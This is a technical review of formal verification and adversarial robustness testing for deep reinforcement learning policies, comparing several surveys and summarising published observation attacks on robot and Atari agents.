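# Static analysis and formal verification of deep reinforcement learning policies: what the surveys show about robustness

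## Policies, robustness and what a proof can say

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make a series of decisions that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied it to robots, games, self-driving cars and medical treatment plans. A network trained this way can do well in thousands of trial runs and still choose badly on an input that none of them contained. Formal verification is meant to rule that out. Given the trained network and a precise statement of how it should behave, a verifier either proves that the statement holds for every input in a chosen set, which may be infinite, or finds an input for which it fails.

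### A robot and its policy

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer a Turtlebot 3, a small, cheap, wheeled research robot, to a target without a map. Seven laser distance sensors (lidar), spaced 30 degrees apart, cover the half-circle in front of the robot, each with a range of one metre. The network receives nine numbers: the seven sensor readings, the angle to the target and the distance to it. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and outputs a number for each of three actions (forward, left and right). The robot takes the action with the highest number, then the sensors take a new reading and the network runs again.

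The standard mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines it by sets of time steps, states and actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's state consists of its position, its heading and the layout of the obstacles. Its reward at each step is three times the reduction in its distance to the target, minus 0.001, plus 1 if it arrives or minus 1 if it collides.

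The robot never has the state itself, only the nine numbers in its observation. Much of the literature uses "state" for both, which is harmless until a sensor fails and changes the observation without changing the state.

A policy, written π, is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time onward, with later ones discounted:

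gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The value function v(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The action-value function q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. With q for the best possible policy, an agent can act optimally by always picking the action with the highest q.

Q-learning estimates those numbers from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair (s, a) towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works as long as a table can hold an entry for every pair. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and a robot's sensor readings are continuous, so a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state and outputs an estimate of q for each action. Training reduces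 the squared difference between the old estimate and the updated one.

In a deep Q-network, "the robot drives forward" means that the forward output exceeds the other two. Other algorithms train the policy more directly. Amir and colleagues used three different algorithms, but a verifier needs only the finished weights.

### Four things a policy can be robust to

The word "robust" covers several different claims, and a policy can satisfy one and fail another.

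The observation may be wrong, as when a smudged sensor reads 0.9 metres but the wall is 0.3 metres away. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this case its usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, model it as a function between the environment and the policy, so that the policy receives the altered state while the environment continues from the true one.

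The world may also respond differently to the same action. On a polished floor, a robot's wheels may slip, so that a 30-degree turn comes out as 25 degrees. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a common way to model this, in which the transition probabilities depend on uncertain physical parameters such as mass or friction. Work on "robust Markov decision processes" assumes the worst transition probabilities within some set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) cautions against confusing this with robustness to altered observations, since papers on both use the word "robust".

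Other agents may get in a robot's way even when its sensors and wheels work correctly, for example when a second robot parks in a doorway. In one task from Gu and colleagues' benchmark, a robot arm has to open a door while another arm obstructs it.

Finally, a policy may face a situation unlike anything in its training. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list poor generalisation to such situations among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies. For example, a robot trained among wooden boxes may behave unexpectedly in front of a glass door.

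A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the observation that an analysis allows, measured in a stated norm, so it covers only robustness to wrong observations. The most common norm is ℓ∞, under which each number may shift independently by up to ε. With ε at 0.05 metres, a lidar reading of 0.30 represents every value from 0.25 to 0.35. ε does not cover friction or obstructive neighbours. Studies of changed dynamics set their own limits, such as a range of permitted masses, but a proof for a limit on mass does not carry over to a limit on sensor error, or vice versa.

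For a single decision, a large enough set of observations would nearly cover all these problems, because they reach the policy through the same nine numbers. It may not cover them over several decisions, because slipping wheels change where the robot ends up, and by the tenth step the resulting error can be far larger than any ε someone chose for sensor noise.

### Writing the requirement down

A specification consists of an input set X and an output condition Y. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to prove about a network f as

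x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

or in words: whenever the input lies in X, the output satisfies Y. Take "never drive forward when an obstacle is ahead". Let l₁ to l₇ be the lidar readings from left to right, so that l₄ points straight ahead, and let d be the distance to the target. Following the encoding of Amir and colleagues, the specification reads:

- X: l₄ ≤ c, every other lᵢ ≥ m, and d ≥ d₀
- Y: max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward

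Here c is a distance so short that one step forward ends in a collision, m is enough clearance to make a turn safe, and d₀ excludes the case in which the robot has already arrived. The requirement would be unfair without the condition on m, because a robot blocked on all sides has no good action. Many tools take the negation of Y as their input, so the answer "satisfiable" means that the tool has found a violation.

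Robustness to altered observations can be specified in the same way. X is the set of all observations within ε of an observation x₀, and Y requires the action chosen at x₀ to keep the highest output. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that the two kinds of property can coincide. If the robot turns away from the wall at x₀, a proof that it does the same throughout X also proves that it does not hit the wall there. But the robustness specification refers only to what the policy already does at x₀, so a policy that drives into the wall at x₀ and at every nearby observation also satisfies it.

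Another advantage of the collision specification is that its X includes every reading with an obstacle close ahead and room at the sides, even readings that never occurred in training. A specification can therefore cover unfamiliar situations, but only if someone can describe them in the nine numbers.

### Testing, static analysis and verification

Testing means running the policy on chosen inputs and looking at the results, so it can cover only a finite number of the effectively infinite possible inputs. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had each reached the target in at least 96% of training runs. They then used verification to check three versions of the collision property, with the obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. They found that 752 of the policies violated at least one version. That figure counts policies with a flaw somewhere in X, not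 how often a robot would run into the flaw, and a policy with a flaw can still succeed in nearly every arena that a simulator generates.

Static analysis means reasoning about a program without running it. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that the term broadly includes style checkers, which prove nothing about behaviour, but they reserve it for analyses that come with a formal guarantee. Static analysis applies to neural networks because a network is a simple program. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes one out in about a dozen lines of code. For each neuron, the code sets a variable to a weighted sum of earlier variables plus a constant, then changes it to zero if it is negative (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Such a program has no loops, and an analyser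 can work through it using ranges of values instead of single values, a technique called bound propagation.

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification. Static analysis is one way to do this. Another is model checking, which explores every possible execution of a finite model of the system.

Falsification, the search for an input that breaks the specification, lies between testing and proof. For neural networks the usual tool is a gradient attack, which follows the slope of the network's outputs towards a bad input. These attacks are fast and scale to very large networks. On the robot's collision properties, with 780 policies and three versions each, the verifier found 2,126 violations and the gradient attack found 1,421, so the attack missed about a third. The property held in the remaining 214 cases, but no attack could have established that, because an attack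 can fail to find a violation that exists.

### Sound, complete, and the price of each

An input in X whose output breaks Y is a counterexample. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example using the function f(x) = x. If x can be anything within 0.1 of 1 and the output must be at least 1, then the input 0.99 is a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" or raises a false alarm about a network that satisfies the property. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, implies that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether that program is correct. Urban and Miné write that tool builders can respond by giving up full automation, generality, or completeness, but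 do not list soundness as an option. Sound and complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks without loops, because these networks are a narrow enough class of programs. However, the problem is NP-complete, and the verifiers' running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Incomplete verifiers buy speed with over-approximation: they compute a set that contains every value the system can take and possibly some that it cannot. If everything in the larger set satisfies Y, then so does everything real, and the answer is sound. The trouble comes when the larger set sticks out of Y. In Urban's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and two neurons compute

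a = x₁ + x₂ + 4 and b = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 3.

The value of a lies between 4 and 6, and b between 3 and 4. They rise together, and a − b stays between 1 and 2. An analysis that tracks only the two separate ranges can conclude only that a − b is between 0 and 3. This overestimate grows in the next layer, until the computed ranges of the two outputs overlap even though one output always exceeds the other, and the analysis raises a false alarm.

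Soundness also depends on assumptions. According to Urban and Miné, complete verifiers typically guarantee their answers only for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network on a robot rounds at every operation. A proof that involves a model of the environment holds only for that model, and somebody has to check by other means that the model matches the real floor and wheels.

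### One decision or a whole journey

Open-loop verification proves a property of a single decision by the network, without considering its environment. The collision specification above is such a property. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the trajectories that the policy and its environment produce together, for instance that a robot starting from any state in a given set never collides. Control engineers use these terms differently, calling a controller open-loop if it ignores feedback, like a cruise control that holds the accelerator in one position regardless of hills. Nearly every learned policy is a closed-loop controller in that sense, even when the proof about it is open-loop.

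ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn away from an intruder. An early prototype compressed its very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Most verification work on these networks has concerned open-loop properties, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the motion of the two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, advice followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, they found trajectories on which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They conclude that satisfying the open-loop properties does not prove the system safe.

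The robot has a milder version of the same problem, in which some policies make it alternate between left and right turns forever. No single turn is a mistake and the robot never collides with anything, but it doesn't reach its destination. Amir and colleagues found that all 260 policies from one of their training algorithms could fall into this loop. A specification must refer to at least two consecutive decisions to express this fault.

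Researchers developed most verification tools for image classifiers, and Landers and Doryab name three ways in which verifying a policy differs. One is that a classifier runs once per picture, while a policy runs at every time step. A guarantee about the policy's behaviour has to hold at every step, which multiplies the work.

A policy's outputs also affect its later inputs. When the robot turns right, each obstacle moves one sensor to the left and a new reading appears at the edge. So the analyst can no longer choose the set of possible inputs at the second decision, because the first decision and the environment determine it. Small deviations can add up, and Marzari and colleagues observe that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

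The last difference is randomness. Some policies draw their actions from a probability distribution, and even a deterministic policy relies on sensors and motors that sometimes fail. "The robot never collides" may then be false for every policy. A bound on the probability of failure is more useful, for example on the chance of a collision within the next fifty steps. To prove such a bound, the analyst needs a model of how often each fault occurs.

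## What the surveys cover and how they classify the methods

Three surveys deal directly with proving properties of learned policies: Landers and Doryab (2023), Marzari and colleagues (2026), and Manganaris and colleagues (2026). Their reference lists overlap so little that each survey gives a different picture of the field. The only work all three cite is a 2015 paper on a deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, and that paper contains no verification.

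### Three ways of sorting the field

Landers and Doryab sort methods by technique, into four groups:

- Replace the network with something easier to check, such as a decision tree trained to imitate it.
- Construct a barrier function, a function of the state that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and use it to block actions that would cross over.
- Compute the reachable set, meaning every state that the policy and its environment can get into from a given set of starting states.
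- Write the system as a graph of states and transitions and search the graph for a violation (model checking).

The surveys note that a method can belong to more than one group. Reachability analysis and model checking are especially close, since both determine which states a system can reach and differ mainly in how they represent that system.

This scheme suits readers who have to build a verifier, but it is less helpful for understanding what a proof guarantees, because methods in the same group can prove very different things. For example, one early model checker, whiRL 1.0, can find a violation within a fixed number of steps but cannot prove that there is none. Another, MOSAIC, gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

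Marzari and colleagues classify methods by whether the answer they give is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision ("step-wise", or open-loop) or a whole trajectory ("multi-step", or closed-loop), and how strong its guarantee is. The third criterion overlaps with the first. All six probabilistic methods in their table of 17 offer a probabilistic guarantee, though one can also give a sound one, so the strength column mainly separates sound formal methods from those that are both sound and complete. They also distinguish methods that stop at one counterexample from those that map the whole unsafe region, which is the set of inputs on which the policy chooses a forbidden action.

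The two formal definitions of a violation differ. The definition based on searching for a counterexample uses Y for the unsafe outputs and counts a single bad input as a violation. Under the definition based on reachability, a policy violates the property only if the entire computed set of outputs lies inside Y. Read literally, the reachability definition would not count a policy that drives into the wall on half of the readings in X as violating the property. To prove safety, a verifier has to show that the computed set contains no unsafe outputs.

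Manganaris and colleagues cover both learning and verification, but only for robots. They classify verification methods by the specifications that each can handle. Only the most expressive class includes requirements on infinitely long behaviour, such as requiring the Turtlebot to keep returning to a charging station forever. Most methods for this class replace the environment with a finite number of discrete states, an assumption that Manganaris and colleagues consider unrealistic in most cases. The middle class includes requirements such as reaching a target without ever hitting a wall, which reachability analysis handles. The narrowest class includes requirements such as never leaving an area or settling at a point, which certificate functions handle. They rank the methods for narrower classes as able to handle larger systems. They treat falsification and run-time monitoring separately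 because neither proves anything before the robot starts.

The surveys can classify the same method quite differently. A 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues learns a short program that imitates a network and steps in when the network is about to do something unsafe. Landers and Doryab classify it under barrier functions, and Manganaris and colleagues under policy learning. Marzari and colleagues, whose survey is about checking policies after training, list a 2019 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues as multi-step verification, but Manganaris and colleagues describe it as a way to train a policy. Marzari and colleagues' table has only three multi-step methods, so reclassifying this one would remove a third of them.

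### Two neighbouring works

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) is a tutorial for control engineers that covers networks first in isolation and then in a feedback loop. Everett divides the tools into propagators, which compute how a set of inputs moves through the network, and partitioners, which split the input set into smaller pieces to get tighter bounds. Researchers had developed the two separately, and the tutorial combines them, so his division describes the parts of one verifier more than it classifies verifiers.

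*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 works that verify the robustness of classifiers. It groups these works by how they state the property, what kind of mathematical problem they reduce the network to, and how they solve that problem. It does not cover policies, but the tools for verifying a policy's individual decisions are largely the same.

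Every input in a classifier's training data has a correct label, so one can check whether the network still gives the right answer after a perturbation. A policy has no such labels, so its robustness can be judged only against what it already does. Meng and colleagues also point out that the result depends on choosing a sensible perturbation. A very small one reveals little about real robustness, and a very large one may change the input so much that a different answer is right. For example, when a lidar reading changes from 0.3 to 0.9 metres, the robot ought to react differently if the wall really is farther away.

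| Survey | Scope | Selection | Sorted by | Problems listed as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landers and Doryab | Verifying deep reinforcement learning | Mostly Google Scholar, emphasis on 2018 or later | Technique | Scale, randomness, several agents, repairing readable policies |
| Marzari and colleagues | Verifying policies after training | Not stated | Type of guarantee, one step or many | Policies with memory, several agents, uncertain environments, rare events, transformers |
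| Manganaris and colleagues | Learning and verifying robot policies | Not stated | Specifications supported | Scale, large models, writing specifications, repair, several agents |
| Everett | Networks alone and in feedback loops | Tutorial built on four earlier works | Propagators and partitioners | Complex or random environments, cameras and lidar, verification during training |
| Meng and colleagues | Robustness of classifiers | Recent papers from three fields, topped up by following citations | Property, reduction, reasoning | Completeness, more complex networks, a general framework |

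### How the authors chose their papers

Landers and Doryab found most of their material through Google Scholar and emphasised methods published in 2018 or later. They do not give their search terms, the number of papers they looked at, or their criteria for excluding papers. The two surveys from 2026 do not describe a selection method.

Meng and colleagues describe their selection in the most detail. They collected recent papers from machine learning, security and software engineering, then filled gaps with approaches covered in three earlier surveys and works cited or benchmarked in the papers on those approaches. They kept only papers whose main contribution was robustness verification. They do not explain how they searched the three fields, so other researchers could follow the same citations but could not repeat the initial search.

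These surveys are not based on a systematic search, so their counts reflect what the authors knew about and thought worth including. In Marzari and colleagues' survey, at least one of the authors contributed to five of the 17 methods in the table and 12 of the 55 references. This isn't improper, since active researchers write surveys and know their own work best. But the table is not a neutral sample, so its share of probabilistic methods can't be taken as their share in the field.

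The surveys' reference lists overlap little, so their coverage depends heavily on who chose the papers. Landers and Doryab's 2023 survey shares nine references with the survey by Marzari and colleagues. Six are about verifying neural networks in general and three are about reinforcement learning in general, so no paper specifically about verifying policies appears in both. Neither Marzari and colleagues nor Manganaris and colleagues cite the 2023 survey, although Manganaris and colleagues list about ten related surveys and share roughly a dozen references with it. The two 2026 surveys have six references in common.

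Differences in scope explain part of this. Marzari and colleagues fill most of their table with tools for single decisions, which they call the most mature class. Manganaris and colleagues focus on trajectories and cite neither Marabou nor α,β-CROWN, two of the main single-decision tools in the other survey. But scope does not explain why a 2026 survey of policy verification includes none of the policy-specific methods in the survey published three years earlier.

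Because each survey selects which methods to cover, a method's absence is not evidence that it failed or that nobody uses it. Differences between the 2023 survey and the 2026 ones do not establish a trend, since the change of authors alone could explain them. Surveys also draw on published papers, so they are likely to miss unpublished attempts that ran out of memory. The true success rate of any family of methods is therefore probably lower than a reader would guess.

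### How little of it concerns robustness

Landers and Doryab's classification has no separate group for robustness. They discuss it in a later section on properties, which cites five works on certifying policies against perturbed inputs and describes two in detail. Two of the five certify a policy by averaging its outputs over random noise, a technique that fits none of the four groups.

Their table of test tasks has 24 rows, each pairing a task with a property. Twelve of the properties are labelled safety, six robustness and three liveness (something good eventually happens). The other three are stability, smoothness and a limit on the size of actions. All six robustness rows concern altered inputs. For example, Pensieve, a system that picks the resolution for streaming video, should make the same choice when its input values change by a small factor.

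Some of the relevant material appears under other labels, however. One row of the table, labelled safety, covers the requirement that a car with adaptive cruise control never hit the car in front, whatever that car does. This is also robustness to another agent. Manganaris and colleagues describe a form of reachability analysis that treats disturbances as an opponent and finds the states from which the system stays safe against the worst of them. This is robustness to a world that responds differently from what the designers expected. For unfamiliar situations, they mostly describe run-time monitors, which raise an alarm when the robot gets into a state unlike its training data but don't prove what the policy will do. All four kinds of robustness therefore get some attention, but under several names, and nobody has gathered them in one place.

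In much of Manganaris and colleagues' survey, "robustness" means a score from signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The score measures how much a recorded trajectory satisfies or violates a requirement. If the Turtlebot must always stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall and its closest approach is 0.5 metres, the score is 0.3. If it comes within 0.1 metres, the score is −0.1. A high score for one trajectory does not mean that the policy tolerates sensor noise. A slightly different sensor reading could make the robot turn left instead of right, and the resulting trajectory might be very different from the recorded one.

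In Marzari and colleagues' table, all three multi-step methods have a cross in the robustness column. Marzari and colleagues treat robustness as a property of single decisions, where it may coincide with safety. Neither 2026 survey cites the works on policy smoothing that Landers and Doryab include, one of which proves a lower bound on the return under perturbed observations. A reader who starts with the newer surveys could easily conclude that no such bounds exist.

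The verification surveys also contain little about attacks. Landers and Doryab cite three works as attacks on policies. One is the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, but the survey mentions neither that model nor the training method that came with it. Marzari and colleagues cite no attack on a reinforcement learning policy, only a well-known 2013 paper on the weaknesses of neural networks in general. Manganaris and colleagues cite the same paper and one on misleading robot path planners with slight perturbations. Everett covers more, though only in passing, citing ten works in which small uncertainties absent from training badly degraded the performance of learned policies. That evidence is the main reason to want a proof, but the later surveys barely use it.

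### Which surveys contain measurements

Of the three surveys of policy verification, only the one by Marzari and colleagues contains measurements. Landers and Doryab recommend ways to evaluate each family of methods but do not collect any values. For simpler policies and barrier functions, they recommend measuring how much reward the safe policy gives up and how often the best unrestricted policy would have broken the safety rule. For reachability and model checking, they recommend measuring running time, the number of undecided properties and the tightness of the bounds. Manganaris and colleagues rate the capabilities of each class of methods as poor, moderate or good, and describe the ratings as approximate.

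Marzari and colleagues compare the running times of several tools and reprint figures on unsafe regions from an earlier paper that Marzari wrote with other co-authors. The running times are for checking robustness to sensor noise in a single decision, and the comparison doesn't show how robust the policies turned out to be. The tasks are aircraft collision avoidance, an aircraft rejoin task, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing a simulated spacecraft. The policies are fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. That description fits a small network like the Turtlebot's fairly well, but not a policy that steers by camera, sets a continuous torque or remembers earlier observations.

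The survey does not compare multi-step verification methods because no standard benchmarks exist for them. It still recommends multi-step methods, or methods that pair a policy with a safety certificate, when a guarantee has to hold over a long run. This advice is sensible, since a proof about a single decision can't provide such a guarantee, but it is based on what the methods are designed to do, and nobody has tested them side by side.

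### Where the surveys agree and differ

The surveys all describe scale as a problem. Landers and Doryab call it a primary challenge for all neural network verification, Marzari and colleagues call it the dominant bottleneck for multi-step methods, and Manganaris and colleagues centre their verification proposals on it. Everett adds that loose bounds compound over time because the network's outputs influence its next inputs. The surveys' reference lists hardly overlap, so the authors probably didn't take this view from one another. That makes their agreement more convincing, even though measurements are lacking.

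The proposed remedies differ. In 2023, Landers and Doryab asked for faster algorithms and tighter bounds, and thought that methods for random environments had received too little attention. Marzari and colleagues propose probabilistic guarantees where worst-case analysis is intractable. Manganaris and colleagues go further and expect progress to come from carefully giving up some of today's strong guarantees in exchange for scale and fewer assumptions. This may suit a household robot, whose surroundings nobody can model exactly, but "verified" could then mean a weaker guarantee in future papers than it now suggests.

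The surveys seem to contradict each other about certificate functions. Manganaris and colleagues list favourable scalability among their advantages, along with not needing an explicit model of the system. Marzari and colleagues object that certificates add modelling assumptions and move the burden of verification without removing it. Much of the conflict disappears when learning a certificate is separated from proving it valid. Researchers can train a certificate on sampled trajectories without writing down a model, and this scales well. However, as Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge, the trained function may violate the required conditions between samples. Ruling that out requires a verifier, which brings back the usual limits on network size, so the view of Marzari and colleagues is the relevant one for anyone who wants a guarantee.

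All three policy surveys list multi-agent systems as an open problem. Marzari and colleagues propose a definition for cooperating agents, under which the team fails if at least one agent, given its own memory and observation, can produce a forbidden output. An advantage of this definition is that each agent can be checked separately. But two robots might approach the same doorway from opposite sides, each making a move that would be safe if the other were not there. Unless the specification for each robot accounts for the other, separate checks will miss the collision. Marzari and colleagues seem aware of this problem, since they leave open when checking agents one at a time is enough.

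The 2026 surveys also cover kinds of network that the 2023 survey does not list among its open problems. Marzari and colleagues discuss recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next. A verifier has to consider every memory state that could arise, but existing methods tend to include impossible ones, which leads to false alarms. Both surveys list transformers as an open problem, and Manganaris and colleagues add diffusion models. They also discuss the earlier step of writing the specification. Precise requirements become harder to state as robots move into places that are harder to model, and a better verifier cannot make up for a specification that omits a hazard such as a glass door.

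None of the three surveys lists the task of measuring how far the strongest known attacks fall short of a policy's proved bound, though readers interested in robustness might expect it near the top. This gap would show how much of a weak guarantee comes from a fragile policy and how much from a loose proof.

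## Attacks and tests: measuring robustness without proof

Researchers usually measure a policy's robustness by attacking it. They choose a perturbation budget ε, run an algorithm that searches for harmful perturbations within it, and report how much reward the policy still collects. The result depends on the quality of the attack as well as the policy. Several policies that looked robust under one attack have failed under a later one with the same budget.

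### From images to policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took an attack on image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method, and turned it on policies. For an image x with correct label y and a training error J, the attack adds the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the error, and the attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. This treats the network as linear near x, which is crude but very fast.

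Huang and colleagues replaced the correct label y with the action the policy rates highest, so the attack pushes the network away from that action. For deep Q-networks, they also converted the action values into probabilities, which change smoothly, but only for the attack. They needed this step because a tiny change to the input rarely alters which action has the highest value, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere.

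The tests covered four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. Each policy received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.001, the attack often cut the score by half or more. One grey level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so rounding to 8 bits erases this perturbation. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the computer, after the image has been converted for the network.

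Another version of the attack limited the sum of all changes (the ℓ₁ norm) instead of the change to each pixel. It could therefore make large changes to a few pixels, and in Pong it drew a fake ball below the real one. This version did the most damage for the same ε, although a person could see the changes.

The attacker does not need the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a substitute policy trained for the same game and fed them to the target. These perturbations did less harm, but in most games they still lowered the score considerably, even when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm.

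### What to change, and when

In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they alter states (in which they include observations), actions, rewards or the model itself, and find that most alter states. Some of the attacks they cover corrupt training, which is a separate security problem from the robustness of a finished policy.

An attacker can also choose when to perturb the policy's input. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) therefore attacked only when the policy had a strong preference, measured as the gap between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions. They perturbed the screen to make the policy choose its least preferred action. Across five Atari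 games, perturbing an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as perturbing every step. A budget for the size of each perturbation therefore leaves out two important factors, how often perturbations occur and whether they fall at critical moments.

Lin and colleagues also lured agents to chosen states. One network predicted the screens that would follow a series of actions, and a planner picked the series that ended closest to the target. A perturbation at each step then induced the next action in the series. In three of the five games, agents reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. In the other two, enemies appeared at random and made the predictions unreliable.

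Attacks on the dynamics leave the observations correct but change how the environment behaves. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the standard example a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues, in which a second network applies disturbances such as forces and earns the negative of the agent's reward. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out that if only the observation changes, any loss comes from a poor action by the agent. A strong enough force, however, can stop even a perfect policy from reaching its target, so a low score under such an attack may only mean that the task has become impossible. Opponents can also do harm through ordinary play, and researchers have trained some that beat strong Go programs.

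### The worst attack is itself a policy

A gradient attack chooses each perturbation without considering what comes later. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks "myopic". Suppose an attacker wants the Turtlebot to crash. Keeping it from taking its best action at every step might only make it wander in open space. Letting it drive normally into a narrow passage and falsifying a single reading there could be more effective.

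Planning of this kind is a reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent's policy π is fixed and depends only on the current observation, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own:

- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ, which must lie within ε of s.
- The reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
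- The probability of moving from s to s′ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s, a, s′), where the sum runs over the agent's actions.

The last line works because the agent no longer learns, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's best policy in that environment is the most damaging sequence of perturbations, and the agent's expected return against it is the worst case. Any other attack leaves the agent with at least as much return, so testing with a weak attack overstates robustness.

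*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turned this result into a practical attack by training a second network as the attacker. The attack requires running the agent but not access to its weights or gradients. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary agent scored 7,117 undisturbed and 5,486 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced its score to 489, and the learned attack reduced it to −660. Someone who tested only with noise would have concluded that the agent keeps 77% of its reward.

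The same paper has a small example with no neural network. An agent crosses a grid using an exact table of optimal actions. An attacker who can misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring cell can make it step into a trap repeatedly. So a smoother network would not remove every weakness, because a policy that is optimal when observations are correct may perform poorly when they are slightly wrong.

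When an agent takes images as input, the attacker has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step. Sun and colleagues split this work between a "director", which learns which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor", which uses gradients to compute a perturbation that does so. The director has far less to learn because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. They proved that the best director still produces the strongest possible attack, provided that the actor solves its part exactly.

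In Pong, a deep Q-network normally won by 21 points. With ε at only 0.0002, a simple gradient attack made it lose by 10, and the director and actor made it lose by 21, the worst possible score. An attacker network that chose pixels directly is also optimal in theory, but with the same amount of training it only reduced the winning margin to 20. An optimality theorem for an attack is therefore no evidence that a particular run of it came near the worst case.

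The differences are just as large for agents trained to be robust. Sun and colleagues measured these average scores on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, over 50 episodes with ε at 0.15:

| Agent's training | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Penalty for changing action within ε (SA-PPO) | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
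| Against a learned attacker, plus the penalty | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Against the director and actor | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

SA-PPO comes from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Before the director-and-actor attack, the SA-PPO agent kept 2,511 points under the strongest known attack. Under the new attack, the same agent scored below zero with the same budget. The agent in the last row scores much better, but nobody knows how it would score under the next attack. The newest attack is also not always the strongest. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent trained against the director and actor kept 2,521 points under that attack and only 1,529 under the older learned one. It is therefore sensible to report the lowest score from several attacks.

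Researchers still train attackers against fixed agents, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* does with a deep Q-network. Other work reduces what the attacker must know. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns only from recordings of the task performed safely, which need not show the robot under attack. It then reads each observation and uses its own imitation of a safe policy to search for a perturbation. The paper applies the perturbation budget ε to raw sensor values before scaling, so its budgets differ between environments, and an ε of 0.1 there is not comparable to an ε of 0.1 on scaled pixels.

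### Searching for failures without an attacker

Software testers instead check whether an agent fails when nobody is trying to fool it. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that attacks often produce unrealistic situations and test robustness instead of compliance with requirements. Their tool, STARLA, searches for episodes (complete sequences of states and actions) that contain a fault.

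A fault is a state that breaks a stated requirement, regardless of the reward. In Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, the fault is moving more than 2.4 units from the centre, and dropping the pole does not count as a fault. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the fault is crossing the left-hand edge of the track.

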